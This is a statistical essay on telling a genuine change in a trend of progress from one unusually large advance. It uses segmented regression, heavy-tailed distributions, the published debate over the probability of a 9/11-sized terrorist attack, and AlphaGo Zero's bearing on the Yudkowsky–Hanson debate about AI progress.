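# Telling a new technological trend from an unusually large single advance

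## What a jump in progress can mean

People track progress in most technologies with some number, such as the top speed of aircraft, the price of solar power, or the share of test questions a computer program answers correctly. Over decades, these numbers often improve at a fairly steady average rate, and engineers, investors and governments extrapolate the trend to plan ahead. But the improvement comes from separate advances that vary greatly in size. Most improve the number a little, while an occasional one improves it as much as several years of ordinary work would.

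When progress jumps above its trend line, the rate of progress may have changed, in which case forecasts from the old line will be further off every year. Or an unchanged process may have produced one of its rare large results, and the old rate still holds from a higher starting point. The two cases look identical when the jump happens. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, describe the general problem that a surprising signal may reflect a new regime or be "just an extreme outcome from the incumbent regime". They give business examples of seeing a shift that isn't there and of missing a real one. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese semiconductor makers move resources into X-ray-based manufacturing, took this for a fundamental shift and moved its own resources too, but the shift did not come. Schwinn, then the dominant American bicycle maker, took the mountain bike for a fad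 in the late 1970s and lost its position.

### Progress as a sum of advances

In a simple model, advances arrive at random moments, λ of them in an average year, and each adds an amount D to the measure, drawn from the same distribution. Expected progress after t years is then λ × t × (mean of D), so the long-run rate of progress is the frequency of advances times their mean size. A field with forty advances a year of a quarter of a point each progresses at ten points a year, and so does a field with one advance of a hundred points every ten years, on average. The two fields differ in lumpiness, which is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances (lumps) rather than many small ones. A regime is a period in which the frequency of advances and the distribution of their sizes both stay the same.

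*A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (Aghion and Howitt, 1990) applies much the same structure to a whole economy. In its model, the logarithm of national output follows a random walk with drift, meaning a series of random steps with a steady average direction. The drift depends on the size and likelihood of innovations, among other things.

Suppose a measure that normally gains ten points a year gains thirty in a month. The most mundane explanation is a large draw, meaning that the process hasn't changed and this particular D happened to be big. In a level jump, a one-time cause from outside the usual run of advances, such as the release of a stock of secret military research, raises the measure, and progress then continues at the old rate. In a trend break, the frequency or mean size of advances has undergone a lasting change, so the rate of progress is different. A trend break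 can begin with or without a jump.

The jump may also be a measurement artefact: someone changed the test or redefined the quantity, and the technology itself didn't advance unusually fast. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts' review of arguments about sudden progress towards artificial general intelligence, gives an extreme example. When the maker of the Xootr, a brand of scooter, finished the first one, the number of Xootrs in the world rose from zero to one, an infinitely large jump relative to all earlier progress in Xootr scooters. AI Impacts sensibly keeps such cases separate.

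A large draw and a level jump lead to the same forecast of the rate of progress, but to different expectations about future jumps. A large draw belongs in the record of past jump sizes, and others like it should occur at long intervals. A level jump whose cause cannot recur gives no reason to expect another.

### The jump and the slope

To separate a jump from a change of rate, statisticians fit one line before a date T and another after it, in a single equation:

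y = a + b·t + c·(after T) + d·(t − T)·(after T) + noise

Here y is the measure, t is time, and (after T) equals 0 before the date T and 1 from T onward. Before T, y follows a straight line that starts at a and rises by b per year. At T the line shifts by c, the size of the jump. From then on it rises by b + d per year, so d is the change in rate. Dividing c by b gives the size of the discontinuity in years, which is how long the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. For example, a jump of 30 points when the earlier rate was 10 points per year is a discontinuity of three years.

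With b at ten points a year, some invented values of c and d put the measure this far above the old line:

| | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump only (c = 30, d = 0) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Change of rate only (c = 0, d = 5) | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| Jump and change of rate (c = 30, d = 5) | 35 | 45 | 80 |

The difference between a jump alone and a jump followed by faster progress is five points after one year, which ordinary noise can easily hide, but it grows to fifty points after ten years. A faster rate without a jump, even if nobody notices it at first, overtakes the jump alone after six years.

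*Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* (Wang, Nonzee and colleagues, 2025) compares this form of the equation, which multiplies d by (t − T), with a common alternative that multiplies d by t alone. Both describe the same pair of lines, but c is the jump at T only in the first form. In the alternative, c is the gap between the two lines at time zero, with the later line extended back to before the change.

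Their worked example compares the monthly rate of acute coronary episodes before and after Sicily banned smoking in indoor public places in January 2005. In the form given above, c is −0.25 per 1,000 people with a standard error of 0.08, a clear drop. In the alternative form, the coefficient in the same position is −0.29 with a standard error of 0.22, and a careless reader would conclude that the ban had no immediate effect. The estimate of d is 0.001 with a standard error of 0.005, which gives no sign of a change in slope. The rate fell once and then kept climbing by about 0.01 a month, as it had before the ban.

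That is the pattern of a level jump without a trend break. The ban makes "level jump" a plausible name for it, but the ban is not in the equation. A lucky draw at the same date would give the same c and d, and so would a change in how hospitals recorded admissions. With enough data, the equation can identify a change of rate, but it can't distinguish between these other explanations.

### Heavy tails

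How surprising a thirty-point jump should be depends on how the sizes of advances are distributed. Under a bell curve, a value at least three standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 740 draws, and one at least six above it about once in a billion. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are still rare but far more common than under a bell curve. The tail exponent measures how fast the frequency of events falls with their size, so a smaller exponent means more very large events. If the exponent is 2, events above twice a given size are a quarter as common as events above that size, and if it is 1, they are half as common.

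This makes "frequency times mean size" a poor guide to progress over any period that people live through. (With an exponent of 1 or less it is no guide at all, because the mean is infinite.) In the earlier example, a field gains a hundred points at once about every ten years. Someone who starts keeping records at a random moment has about a 60% chance of seeing no progress for the first five years. When the hundred points arrive, the chart seems to show the end of a long stagnation, although the long-run rate was ten points a year throughout. Heavy-tailed fields show a milder version of this. A period without a very large advance usually has a slope below the long-run rate, so a trend line fitted to it is too low, and the next large advance lands far above that line.

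Advances in technology also accumulate, which makes a new trend harder to identify. Thermometer errors scatter around the true temperature and cancel out, but an advance in technology stays, and every later point builds on it. *Spurious Break* (Nunes, Kuan and Newbold, 1995) showed that when shocks accumulate, an analyst can estimate a break near the middle of a series that has none. *Spurious number of breaks* (Nunes, Newbold and Kuan, 1996) showed that a standard criterion for choosing the number of breaks, which Nunes and colleagues regard as a possible proxy for judging the graph by eye, also finds breaks that are not there. Both results hold even without heavy-tailed shocks.

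Looking at yearly gains instead of the running total removes the accumulation, but the very large advances then appear as outliers, which cause problems for formal break tests. *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (Fearnhead and Rigaill, 2016) reports that many traditional methods add extra changepoints to fit the outliers. In simulations in *Exact Multiple Change-Point Detection Via Smallest Valid Partitioning* (2026), a standard method did substantially worse under heavy-tailed noise, whatever the size of the change it had to find. A method built to resist outliers did better, but it raised more false alarms than the paper's new methods.

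In simulations of random walks with drift, *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) found that heavy-tailed shocks raised forecast errors mostly at short horizons and had little effect at long ones. The shocks were fairly mild, with tail exponents of 3 and 7. I would not extend the result to exponents below 2, where the variance is infinite.

A long period with little progress followed by a leap can also result from how a technology's components depend on one another. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) models a technology as a set of components in which improving one means also changing those linked to it. When a few components hold back the rest, progress can stall for a long time and then occasionally jump, even though the model's rules stay the same.

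### What one jump is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use here in terms of odds:

odds of a new regime after the jump = odds before the jump × (probability of such a jump under the new regime ÷ probability under the old regime)

In an invented example, the chance of a new regime before the jump is 2%, so the odds are 2 to 98. A jump this large has a probability of 1% under the old regime and 10% under the new one. Because the jump is ten times as likely under the new regime, the odds become 20 to 98, or a chance of about 17%. The chance that the old regime still holds is therefore about 83%, nearly five times the chance of a new one. The 1% is only the probability of such a jump if the old regime holds.

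A second, independent jump of the same kind multiplies the odds by ten again. They are now 200 to 98, a chance of about 67%. This fits economist Robin Hanson's remark on his blog Overcoming Bias that two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence than one.

All three inputs are guesses. The 2% should be based on how often regimes change in comparable fields, which few people have counted. It also needs a stated period, because a 2% chance of a change every year amounts to an 18% chance of at least one change in ten years. If the starting probability were 10% instead of 2%, a single jump would raise the chance of a new regime to 53%. The 1% describes the far tail of the old distribution, where there are hardly any data. If the tail is heavier than supposed and the true figure is 5%, the jump raises the chance of a new regime only from 2% to about 4%.

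The 10% is probably the least reliable of the three, because nobody has yet observed the new regime. Anyone who describes it only after seeing the jump can choose a description under which the jump was almost certain, and so get nearly any answer they like.

The calculation also assumes that the jumps are independent, and there is evidence against this. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) collected more than 6.8 million solutions to some 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including superconducting materials, AI benchmarks and Formula 1 racing. In all nine, new records came in bursts separated by long periods without any. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the wait for the next one tended to be, while frequent records tended to be followed by more. If one large advance makes another more likely even in the old regime, the second jump is weaker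 evidence of a new trend than the calculation assumed. If the second jump's old-regime probability is 4% instead of 1%, and the 10% stays the same, the probability of a new trend after both jumps is about 34% instead of 67%. The 4% is an invented figure too. Yin and Wang count records and the attempts between them, so their results are more direct evidence about when advances happen than about how large they are.

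People use these inputs poorly even when they know them exactly. In Massey and Wu's experiments, subjects watched a computer draw balls from a mostly red urn, knowing that at any draw it might switch for good to a mostly blue one. They also knew the mix in each urn and the chance of a switch. After each ball, they gave the probability that the switch had happened. Subjects paid too much attention to the balls and too little to the system that produced them. Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, put the chance of a switch after the same two blue balls at 17% when the urns are similar and switches uncommon, and above 90% when the urns differ sharply and switches are frequent. Twenty rounds of practice with one system reduced subjects' neglect of it only modestly.

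The experiments suggest that people will overreact relatively more when signals are noisy and the system is stable. Both conditions hold for a technology with heavy-tailed advances and rare regime shifts. The prediction is only relative, since subjects in Massey and Wu's first study underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions.

### Observations that separate the readings

The size of a jump is known immediately, and it mainly helps in judging whether the jump could plausibly be a large draw from the usual distribution of advances. AI Impacts describes a 2007 discontinuity in computer chess worth a little over five years of earlier progress. It also reports that jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare on measures people naturally care about, and it had verified around five of them. A twenty-year jump is therefore less plausible as a large draw than a three-year jump, and how much less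 depends on the tail of the distribution. Size is much less useful for distinguishing a level jump from a trend break, since both can begin with a jump of the same size, c.

Progress after the jump is better evidence, because only a trend break keeps widening the gap above the old line. But the detection lag, which is the time between a change of trend and the point at which data can show it, could easily be several years for the cases in the table above. A few fast years are also weak evidence of a new trend unless they last longer than an ordinary burst of records. In the model that Yin and Wang fit to their records, innovators sometimes try a wholly new solution and otherwise refine the best one so far, one component at a time. Each success opens the next component to improvement, so records cluster even though the process that produces them stays the same.

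Other measures can quickly expose an artefact. If someone rewrote one test, scores on unrelated tests should not move. But a real advance can also show up in some measures and not others. AI Impacts points out that nuclear weapons were a discontinuity in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. Its tentative explanation is that when people expect a large gain from crossing a threshold, they spend heavily to cross it, which offsets much of the gain. AI Impacts also expects narrow measures, such as scooter miles per dollar, to move more abruptly than broad ones, such as transport miles per dollar. A jump in a broad measure is therefore harder to attribute to the choice of measure. Several measures moving together are stronger evidence if they do not share the same underlying data.

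Knowing what caused a jump can settle whether it begins a new trend when the data series alone cannot. If the test was revised, the jump may be an artefact of the revision. A windfall that cannot recur raises the level of progress once, without changing the rate afterwards. A new method that others can copy and build on is a reason to expect more frequent or larger advances, and so a trend break. However, somebody will propose a cause after any large jump, so a proposed cause is stronger evidence if it was named beforehand, or if neighbouring fields that lack it continue to progress at their old rate.

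## The attacks of 11 September 2001: one very large event and the old distribution

On 11 September 2001, members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners, flew two of them into the World Trade Center in New York, and killed nearly 3,000 people in all. Many people concluded that terrorism had entered a new era. White (2013) recalls in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* that the attacks "appeared to be a harbinger of increased terrorism and violence in the 21st century".

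A terrorist attack is not an advance in technology, and death tolls don't build on one another, so there is no trend line here with a jump or a slope. The question of whether a very large event came from a changed process or from the old one is the same, though. Databases also list thousands of attacks, far more than the recorded advances in most technologies, which makes this a good case for showing how to estimate the tail of a distribution. (The case of AlphaGo Zero takes up terrorism as an analogy for progress in AI.)

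### The chance of one attack this large

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how likely an attack as large as that of 11 September was if the process behind terrorist attacks had not changed. They used the RAND-MIPT database, which lists 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007, and counted the attack on New York as one event with 2,749 deaths. That was about five and a half times the toll of the next largest event, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, which killed about 500.

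Clauset and Woodard model only the tail of the distribution, the attacks that killed at least some minimum number of people, xmin, because smaller attacks are so numerous that they would otherwise determine the shape of the curve. A 2009 report for the US Department of Defense had applied a single power law to attacks of every size and put the chance of a 9/11-sized attack at 23%. Clauset and Woodard repeated that calculation with better inputs and got 18%. But the same curve implies that 4.0% of deadly attacks kill ten or more people, while the actual share is 7.5%. When they fitted the curve only to attacks that killed at least ten people, the estimated chance of a 9/11-sized attack rose to 32%.

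The full procedure has six steps:

1. Remove the New York attack from the data, so that it can't influence the curve that will judge it.
2. Draw a new data set of the same size at random from the remaining attacks. The draws are with replacement, so some attacks appear several times and others not at all. Statisticians call this a bootstrap sample, and it imitates how differently the record might have turned out by chance.
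3. Choose xmin. For each candidate value, fit the curve to the attacks at or above it and find the largest gap between the fitted and the observed cumulative shares. Keep the value with the smallest such gap. (In a simpler version, xmin is always 10.)
4. Fit the curve's parameters by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values under which the sampled data would have been most probable.
5. Compute the chance that at least one attack in the tail kills 2,749 people or more. This is 1 − F^(n + 1), where F is the chance that a single tail attack is smaller than that and n is the number of tail attacks in the sample. The extra 1 stands for the attack that step 1 removed.
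6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 ten thousand times. The average is the estimate, and the spread gives a 90% interval.

A simplified version of the calculation uses the best-fitting power law. Its exponent, α = 2.4, describes how fast the frequency of individual death tolls falls with their size. For the number of attacks at or above a given size, the exponent is α − 1, or 1.4, so attacks that kill at least twice as many people are about 38% as common. The chance that an attack with at least 10 deaths reaches 2,749 is (2,749 ÷ 10)^−1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. The database has 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths, so the chance that at least one of them reaches 2,749 is 32%.

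Clauset and Woodard also tried two other curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal. Both eventually fall faster than any power law, but they can stay close to a power law over the range of sizes in the data.

| Tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, xmin fixed at 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, xmin chosen anew each time | 35% | 18–67% |
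| Stretched exponential, xmin fixed at 10 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal, xmin fixed at 10 | 11% | 6–17% |

The second interval is so wide because xmin is 4 or 5 in 15% of the samples, which gives a much heavier tail. Clauset and Woodard use 1% as the threshold for a statistically unlikely event. They conclude that the size of the attack was not an outlier, because all four estimates are well above that threshold.

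They also tested the procedure on simulated data. In one experiment they planted an outlier with a true probability of 0.1%, and the method estimated that probability roughly correctly from a few hundred observations. This suggests that the calculation is sound and works on small samples. But they drew the simulated data from the same kind of power law they fitted, so the experiment can't show how well the method works when the real tail has another shape.

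### The largest event and the second largest

The attacks were several times as deadly as any that newspaper readers in 2001 had heard of. A gap that large looks like a break with the past to readers who haven't modelled the distribution of earlier attacks. The following calculation illustrates how often an unchanged power law produces such a gap.

Suppose the second-largest event has size s. The largest is then a single draw from the part of the tail above s. A power law has the same shape above any starting point, so the chance that this draw exceeds r times s is

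r^−(α − 1)

regardless of s and of the number of events. With r = 5.5 and α = 2.4, this is 5.5^−1.4, or about 9%. In 38% of such data sets, the largest event would be more than double the second. The result depends on α, as one would expect: 13% with α = 2.2 and 4% with α = 2.9.

The same formula applies to new records. When an attack breaks the old record, the chance that it does so by a factor of at least 5.5 is again 9%, or about one new record in eleven. That is uncommon, but it isn't rare enough to show that the process has changed. The formula also explains why size rankings say little about heavy-tailed events. The largest attack ranks first whether it beats the second by 5% or by 450%. (The case of the *Great Eastern* takes up percentile ranks.)

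### How much one event should change the estimate

If the attack came from the old distribution, it is also a new data point about that distribution. One might expect such an extreme point to change the estimate a great deal. For a power law, the maximum-likelihood estimate is approximately

α = 1 + n ÷ Σ ln(x ÷ xmin)

where n is the number of attacks in the tail, x is the death toll of each, and the sum runs over all of them. As a second illustration, take 1,000 tail attacks with xmin = 10 and α = 2.40. The sum must then be 1,000 ÷ 1.4, or about 714. The New York attack adds ln(274.9), which is 5.6, and raises n to 1,001. The new α is 2.39.

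Including the 11 September attack in the data raises the estimated chance that a tail attack kills at least 2,749 people from 3.85 to 4.06 in 10,000, an increase of just over 5%. Because the formula uses logarithms, an attack with 275 times the minimum death toll counts only as much as about eight average ones, and the data contain a thousand others. Someone who already accepted the power law therefore had almost nothing to revise after the attack, while those who had assumed a thin tail had to give up that assumption.

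This depends on having a thousand relevant events. If only 33 attacks are relevant, with xmin = 100 and the same α, adding the New York attack raises the estimated chance by more than half. Removing the event in step 1 therefore has little effect in a large sample but makes the tail look noticeably lighter in a small one, which matters for the main objection to the study.

### The choice of tail

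Clauset and Woodard compared the curves using likelihood-ratio tests, which compare how probable the data are under two models. They found no significant difference between the power law and either the log-normal (p = 0.78) or the stretched exponential (p = 0.44). The three curves agree over the range of sizes with many recorded attacks, but they differ at the very large sizes in question here, where there are almost none.

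The *Annals of Applied Statistics* published the study with several comments by other statisticians. Reich and Porter (2013), in their *Discussion*, used the generalised Pareto distribution, a standard choice for extreme values. It has one more parameter than the power law, and that parameter determines whether the tail is heavy, light or cut off at a maximum. They also left out the New York attack and varied the threshold.

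| Attacks used for the fit | Number | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 deaths | 853 | 9% | 3–18% |
| More than 50 deaths | 102 | 1% | 0–7% |
| More than 100 deaths | 33 | about 0 | 0–0.2% |

With the highest threshold, the fitted curve has an upper limit of roughly 3,300 deaths. Reich and Porter argue for high thresholds because they doubt that all 853 attacks with more than ten deaths are comparable to 9/11. They compare the attacks to rain in the southern United States, where most of it comes from ordinary thunderstorms but most extreme rain comes from tropical storms, so data on thunderstorms are of little use for estimating the extremes.

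In their reply, *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard make two arguments for the simpler curve. The first is that the power law was the only tail model for which anyone had published a mechanism that would produce it in terrorism. The second is that a flexible curve fitted to few events is likely to overfit, or follow accidents of the sample. The first argument is fairly weak, since they say it is still unknown which of the mechanisms, if any, is correct. The second is stronger, because thirty-three attacks are very little evidence about an attack 27 times the threshold, and in a sample that small, leaving out the largest event makes a difference. Reich and Porter acknowledge that the power-law results are much less sensitive to the threshold, and they don't call the original analysis inappropriate.

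But the power law may also fit the largest attacks poorly. Mohler (2013), in another *Discussion*, used it to calculate how large the largest attack over the forty years would be. With α = 2.4, there is a 5% chance that the largest attack kills more than about 12,000 people and a 1% chance that it kills more than about 37,000. Mohler asks whether attacks with knives or firearms can kill 10,000 people. If they can't, the real tail must eventually fall faster than the power law, which therefore overstates the chance of very large attacks.

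Mohler found signs of a bend in the distribution for attacks with explosives, the weapon type with the highest estimated chance of a 9/11-sized event, at 37%. A single power law fits the 40 to 50 deadliest of these attacks poorly. When he let the slope change at 80 deaths, the estimate fell to about 4%. However, he chose the 80 by looking at the graph, the bent curve fits better only at p = 0.07, and he concedes that there may be too few events to estimate the tail. Schoenberg (2013), also in a *Discussion*, suggests a tapered Pareto distribution, which seismologists use for earthquakes and which follows a power law at first and then falls off exponentially. Schoenberg thinks 9/11 might be an outlier under this distribution but did not fit it to the attacks.

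The intervals are not entirely reliable either. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in their *Discussion*, simulated data with a known answer and checked how often the procedure's 90% intervals contained it. The share was close to 90% in four of six set-ups, but 64% and 71% in the other two. One of these failures occurred when the true distribution was a generalised Pareto and the procedure chose its own threshold. It tended to set the threshold too low, which made the estimated tail too heavy.

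The dispute matters because the less likely such an attack was under the old regime, the more strongly it can support a new one. The probability of at least one such attack under a new regime can't be more than 100%, so if it was 30% under the old regime, Bayes' rule lets the attack multiply the odds of a new regime by at most 3.3. That would raise an invented starting chance of 2%, as before, to about 6% at most. With the log-normal's 11%, the limit is about 15%. With Reich and Porter's 1%, at the middle threshold, it is 67%, and with their highest threshold there is practically no limit. So a person who accepts any of the curves in the original study should have become only slightly more inclined to believe in a new regime, while a person who trusts the high-threshold fits could reasonably have become convinced. The curves in the original study seem the better guide, mainly because they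 use far more data, but Mohler's bend is a good reason to lean towards the lower end of their range.

### Comparable attacks

The estimate also depends on which attacks are used to calculate it. Attacks in economically developed countries, such as the one on New York, make up 5.3% of the database. When Clauset and Woodard analysed these separately, the chance of a 9/11-sized attack was 3% if the procedure chose xmin and 22% if xmin was fixed at 10. They also sorted attacks by weapon. The hijacked airliners fall under "other or unknown", where the estimate is about 6%, with an interval from 0 to 24%. Mohler takes this as a reason to doubt that all types of attack belong in one distribution.

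A broader class of events, by contrast, makes the attack on New York look less unusual. The Global Terrorism Database uses a wider definition of terrorism that includes some genocidal and criminal killings. Its second-largest event is a massacre of Tutsi refugees in Rwanda in April 1994, with 1,180 reported deaths. The New York attack is only 2.3 times as large, and the estimated chance of an event the size of that attack is 53%, with an interval of 12% to 85%. The power law fits these data less well than the RAND-MIPT data, perhaps because so many of the reported death tolls are round numbers.

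None of these classes is obviously the right one. A class limited to coordinated suicide hijackings would have almost no members, so any large event in it would look unprecedented.

### What the data before 2001 could show

Another argument is that nobody using data up to 2000 would have expected an attack like this. No trend in death tolls led up to it, and nobody had yet used airliners to kill thousands of people on the ground. Clauset and Woodard's main estimates don't fully answer this argument, because their data run to 2007 and leave out only the 11 September attacks.

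Another problem with the 30% estimate is that it counts each of the 13,274 deadly attacks as a chance for a very large event, although most of them happened after 2001. About 1,600 happened before 1998, and the average for 1998 to 2002 was about 400 a year, so roughly 3,000 had happened by the end of 2001. With this rough count, the same power law gives about an 8% chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack by then, considerably less than 30%.

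Clauset and Woodard did run a check on data that end before 1998, and it supports the opposite conclusion. The estimated chance was 47.5%, with an interval from 31% to 61%, because the tail in those years was much heavier (α = 1.92). The comparison is not like for like, though, because before 1998 the database mainly covers international attacks, where the attackers and target are from different countries, and these have a heavier tail than domestic ones. Still, the attack on New York was international, and an analyst who fitted this curve in 1998 would have considered an event of that size entirely possible.

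A chance of 11–35% over forty years is about 0.3–1.1% a year. The argument is correct that the attack was unexpected, in the sense that nobody could have forecast it for 2001 from figures like these. But an event with a 1% chance in any given year does not require a change of regime to explain it, since anyone who watches for decades will see a few such events. The data before 2001 do not rule out a new era, but the old distribution could also have produced the attack.

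### Dragon kings

Sornette (2009) makes a more general form of the thunderstorm argument in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*. He argues that some extreme events are larger than even a heavy-tailed distribution of the other events would suggest, because they have a cause of their own. He calls them dragon kings, after monarchs who are richer than the distribution of their subjects' wealth would suggest.

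One of Sornette's examples is Paris. The sizes of French cities follow a power law, but Paris is several times larger than the sizes of the other cities suggest. He attributes this to centuries of centralised government, which kept adding to the city's importance. Another example is a material under constant stress. It cracks in many small events whose energies follow a power law, until a runaway crack breaks it and releases many times more energy than any earlier event.

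Stock market crashes show how such a cause can be missed in the data. The Nasdaq falls 10% in one day about once in four years, or one trading day in a thousand. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would occur about once in four million years. But crashes of that size have happened several times in recent decades, because during a crash each fall makes the next more likely. The run of losses as a whole lies outside the usual distribution, even though no single day's fall does.

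Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, review ways to test for dragon kings. One test divides the average log-size of the suspected dragon kings by that of the other events. By this test, London is a dragon king among British cities, and Germany has none. They also summarise work by Janczura and Weron on insured losses from catastrophes between 1990 and 2004, including the attack on the World Trade Center. When Janczura and Weron fitted a power law to only the largest losses, the attack lay within the ordinary tail, as did Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake. When they fitted a curve to all the losses, the two largest were outliers. The result again depends on which data are used, but here the attack looks ordinary when only the largest events are fitted, the reverse of Reich and Porter's result for deaths.

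A good fit to the power law doesn't rule out a separate cause. Sornette and Ouillon report that hurricanes don't stand above the power law in rainfall data. Yet hurricanes are a different kind of storm, which draws energy from warm seawater and can last for weeks. They make the very largest rain events much more common. The plot against New York, which took long planning and coordination, may likewise have differed in kind from most attacks and still have produced a death toll near the curve.

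A dragon king also need not begin a new regime. The rest of the distribution can stay as it was, with an additional source of rare large events. Forecasters then can't use the small events to estimate how often the large ones happen, and after a single dragon king they have only one observation of a large one.

### What did change

Deadly terrorist attacks became more frequent after 2001. The database lists 180 in 1999 and 3,555 in 2006, about twenty times as many. Clauset and Woodard attribute much of the increase to the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan. Without those two countries, the count is still 857 in 2002 and 673 in 2006. But the share of deadly attacks that killed at least ten people stayed near 8%, or near 7% without the two countries.

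This was a change of regime, but only in how often attacks happened. Under the power law above, the higher frequency raised the chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack from about 0.6% at the 1999 rate to about 11% at the 2006 rate. People who expected more terrorism after 2001 were right about the number of attacks, though the size of the New York attack gave them little reason to expect this. The evidence for the increase is in the yearly counts, which consist mostly of small attacks.

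The 2001 attacks also affected the frequency of later ones, because the United States invaded Afghanistan in response. An event can be an ordinary draw from the old distribution and still change what happens next, because people react to it. The counts can't show how much of the increase came about this way.

This history bears on the most common objection to the study, that it treats attacks as independent draws from an unchanging distribution. Clauset and Woodard write that it would be foolish to believe this assumption in a strong sense. Schoenberg finds the changing yearly counts hard to reconcile with it, and adds that death tolls can follow a power law whether or not the attacks are independent. The changing frequency matters less than it seems for the estimates of the past, because Clauset and Woodard fix the total number of attacks at the actual figure. A change in the distribution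 of sizes would matter much more. The steady 8% is some evidence against such a change, but it describes the boundary at ten deaths and not the far tail.

All of this concerns only deaths. Paddock (2013), in the journal's *Editorial*, notes that commenters also questioned how useful casualty counts are as a measure of an attack's impact. 9/11 might well stand much further from other attacks in political impact than it does in deaths.

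### The forecast for 2012–2021

Clauset and Woodard used the same method, this time including the New York attack, to forecast the chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack in the ten years from 2012. They gave three scenarios because the forecast depended heavily on the number of attacks.

| Deadly attacks per year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 400 (level of 1998–2002) | 12% | 7% | 4% |
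| About 2,000 (level of 2007) | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| About 10,000 | 94% | 82% | 64% |

The frequency of attacks matters more here than the choice of curve. Mohler tried to narrow down the frequency with a model in which the rate fluctuates around a long-run average. He expected between 1,000 and 3,000 attacks with ten or more deaths over the decade, which fits the middle scenario best, although he used the Global Terrorism Database. White is more sceptical of extrapolated rates. Three of the ten US presidents between 1865 and 1901 were assassinated, and a forecaster in 1902 who relied on the previous forty years would have expected five more in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

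No terrorist attack between 2012 and 2021 killed as many as 2,749 people. At the 2007 rate, the chance of this outcome was between 54% and 81% under the three curves, so it is consistent with the forecast but tests it only weakly. It favours the log-normal over the power law by only 1.5 to 1. If attacks had run at 10,000 a year, the same outcome would favour the log-normal by more than 6 to 1. No matching count exists to show which scenario came closest. According to *What is the probability of a 9/11-size terrorist attack?* (2011), a blog post by Clauset, the US government had ended the data collection behind the RAND-MIPT figures a few years earlier.

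The absence of another attack on the scale of 9/11 is more informative about whether a new era began. Suppose that from late 2001 such attacks had occurred once every five years on average. The chance of seeing none in the next twenty years would then be about 2%. Under the old distribution of sizes, with 2,000 deadly attacks a year throughout, it would be between 29% and 65%. The absence is therefore strong evidence against an era of frequent attacks on this scale, but hardly any evidence against a smaller increase. If the new rate were one such attack every twenty years, the chance of seeing none would be 37%, and a change that small could take many decades to detect.

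## AlphaGo Zero, 2017: the terrorism analogy applied to AI progress

On 18 October 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself to play the board game Go. After three days of practice, it beat an earlier DeepMind program that had defeated a world champion, by 100 games to 0. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could be dangerous, took this as evidence that AI progress in general can be very fast. Economist Robin Hanson replied that one large advance should barely change estimates of AI progress, just as one huge terrorist attack barely changes the estimated distribution of attacks.

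This reasoning mostly holds for terrorism, because about a thousand comparable attacks are on record and death tolls clearly measure their size. AI has no such list of past advances and no agreed unit for their size.

### A program that learned from itself

Go was hard for computers because a game can continue in too many ways to search them all. DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo programs learned first from human games. One beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and another beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and at first played random moves.

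Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's training as a loop in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search procedure uses these outputs to run 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and it usually finds a better move than the network alone would. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search results and its estimate closer to the actual winner. The improved network makes the next searches stronger, which produce better games to learn from.

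After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol and had trained for several months. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on expert human moves. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training.

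### Yudkowsky's inference

Yudkowsky and Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about what they called "foom", a rapid rise in the intelligence of one AI that improves itself. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting this to take weeks or hours. Hanson expected growth to spread across the economy, because capable AI would need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many components from many firms.

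Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that the program fitted his side of the debate better. It discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. It was simpler than its predecessors, and one laboratory had built it without a market of component suppliers. In two years, Go programs had gone from being nowhere near able to beat a professional to being far stronger than any human, without any AI having to redesign itself. He called this "an element of evidence" and conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself.

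AlphaGo Zero's three days of training are less startling given how much play they contained. The program played 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is over twelve years of continuous play. DeepMind would have had to run about 1,500 games at once to fit it into three days, so the speed came partly from a great deal of hardware.

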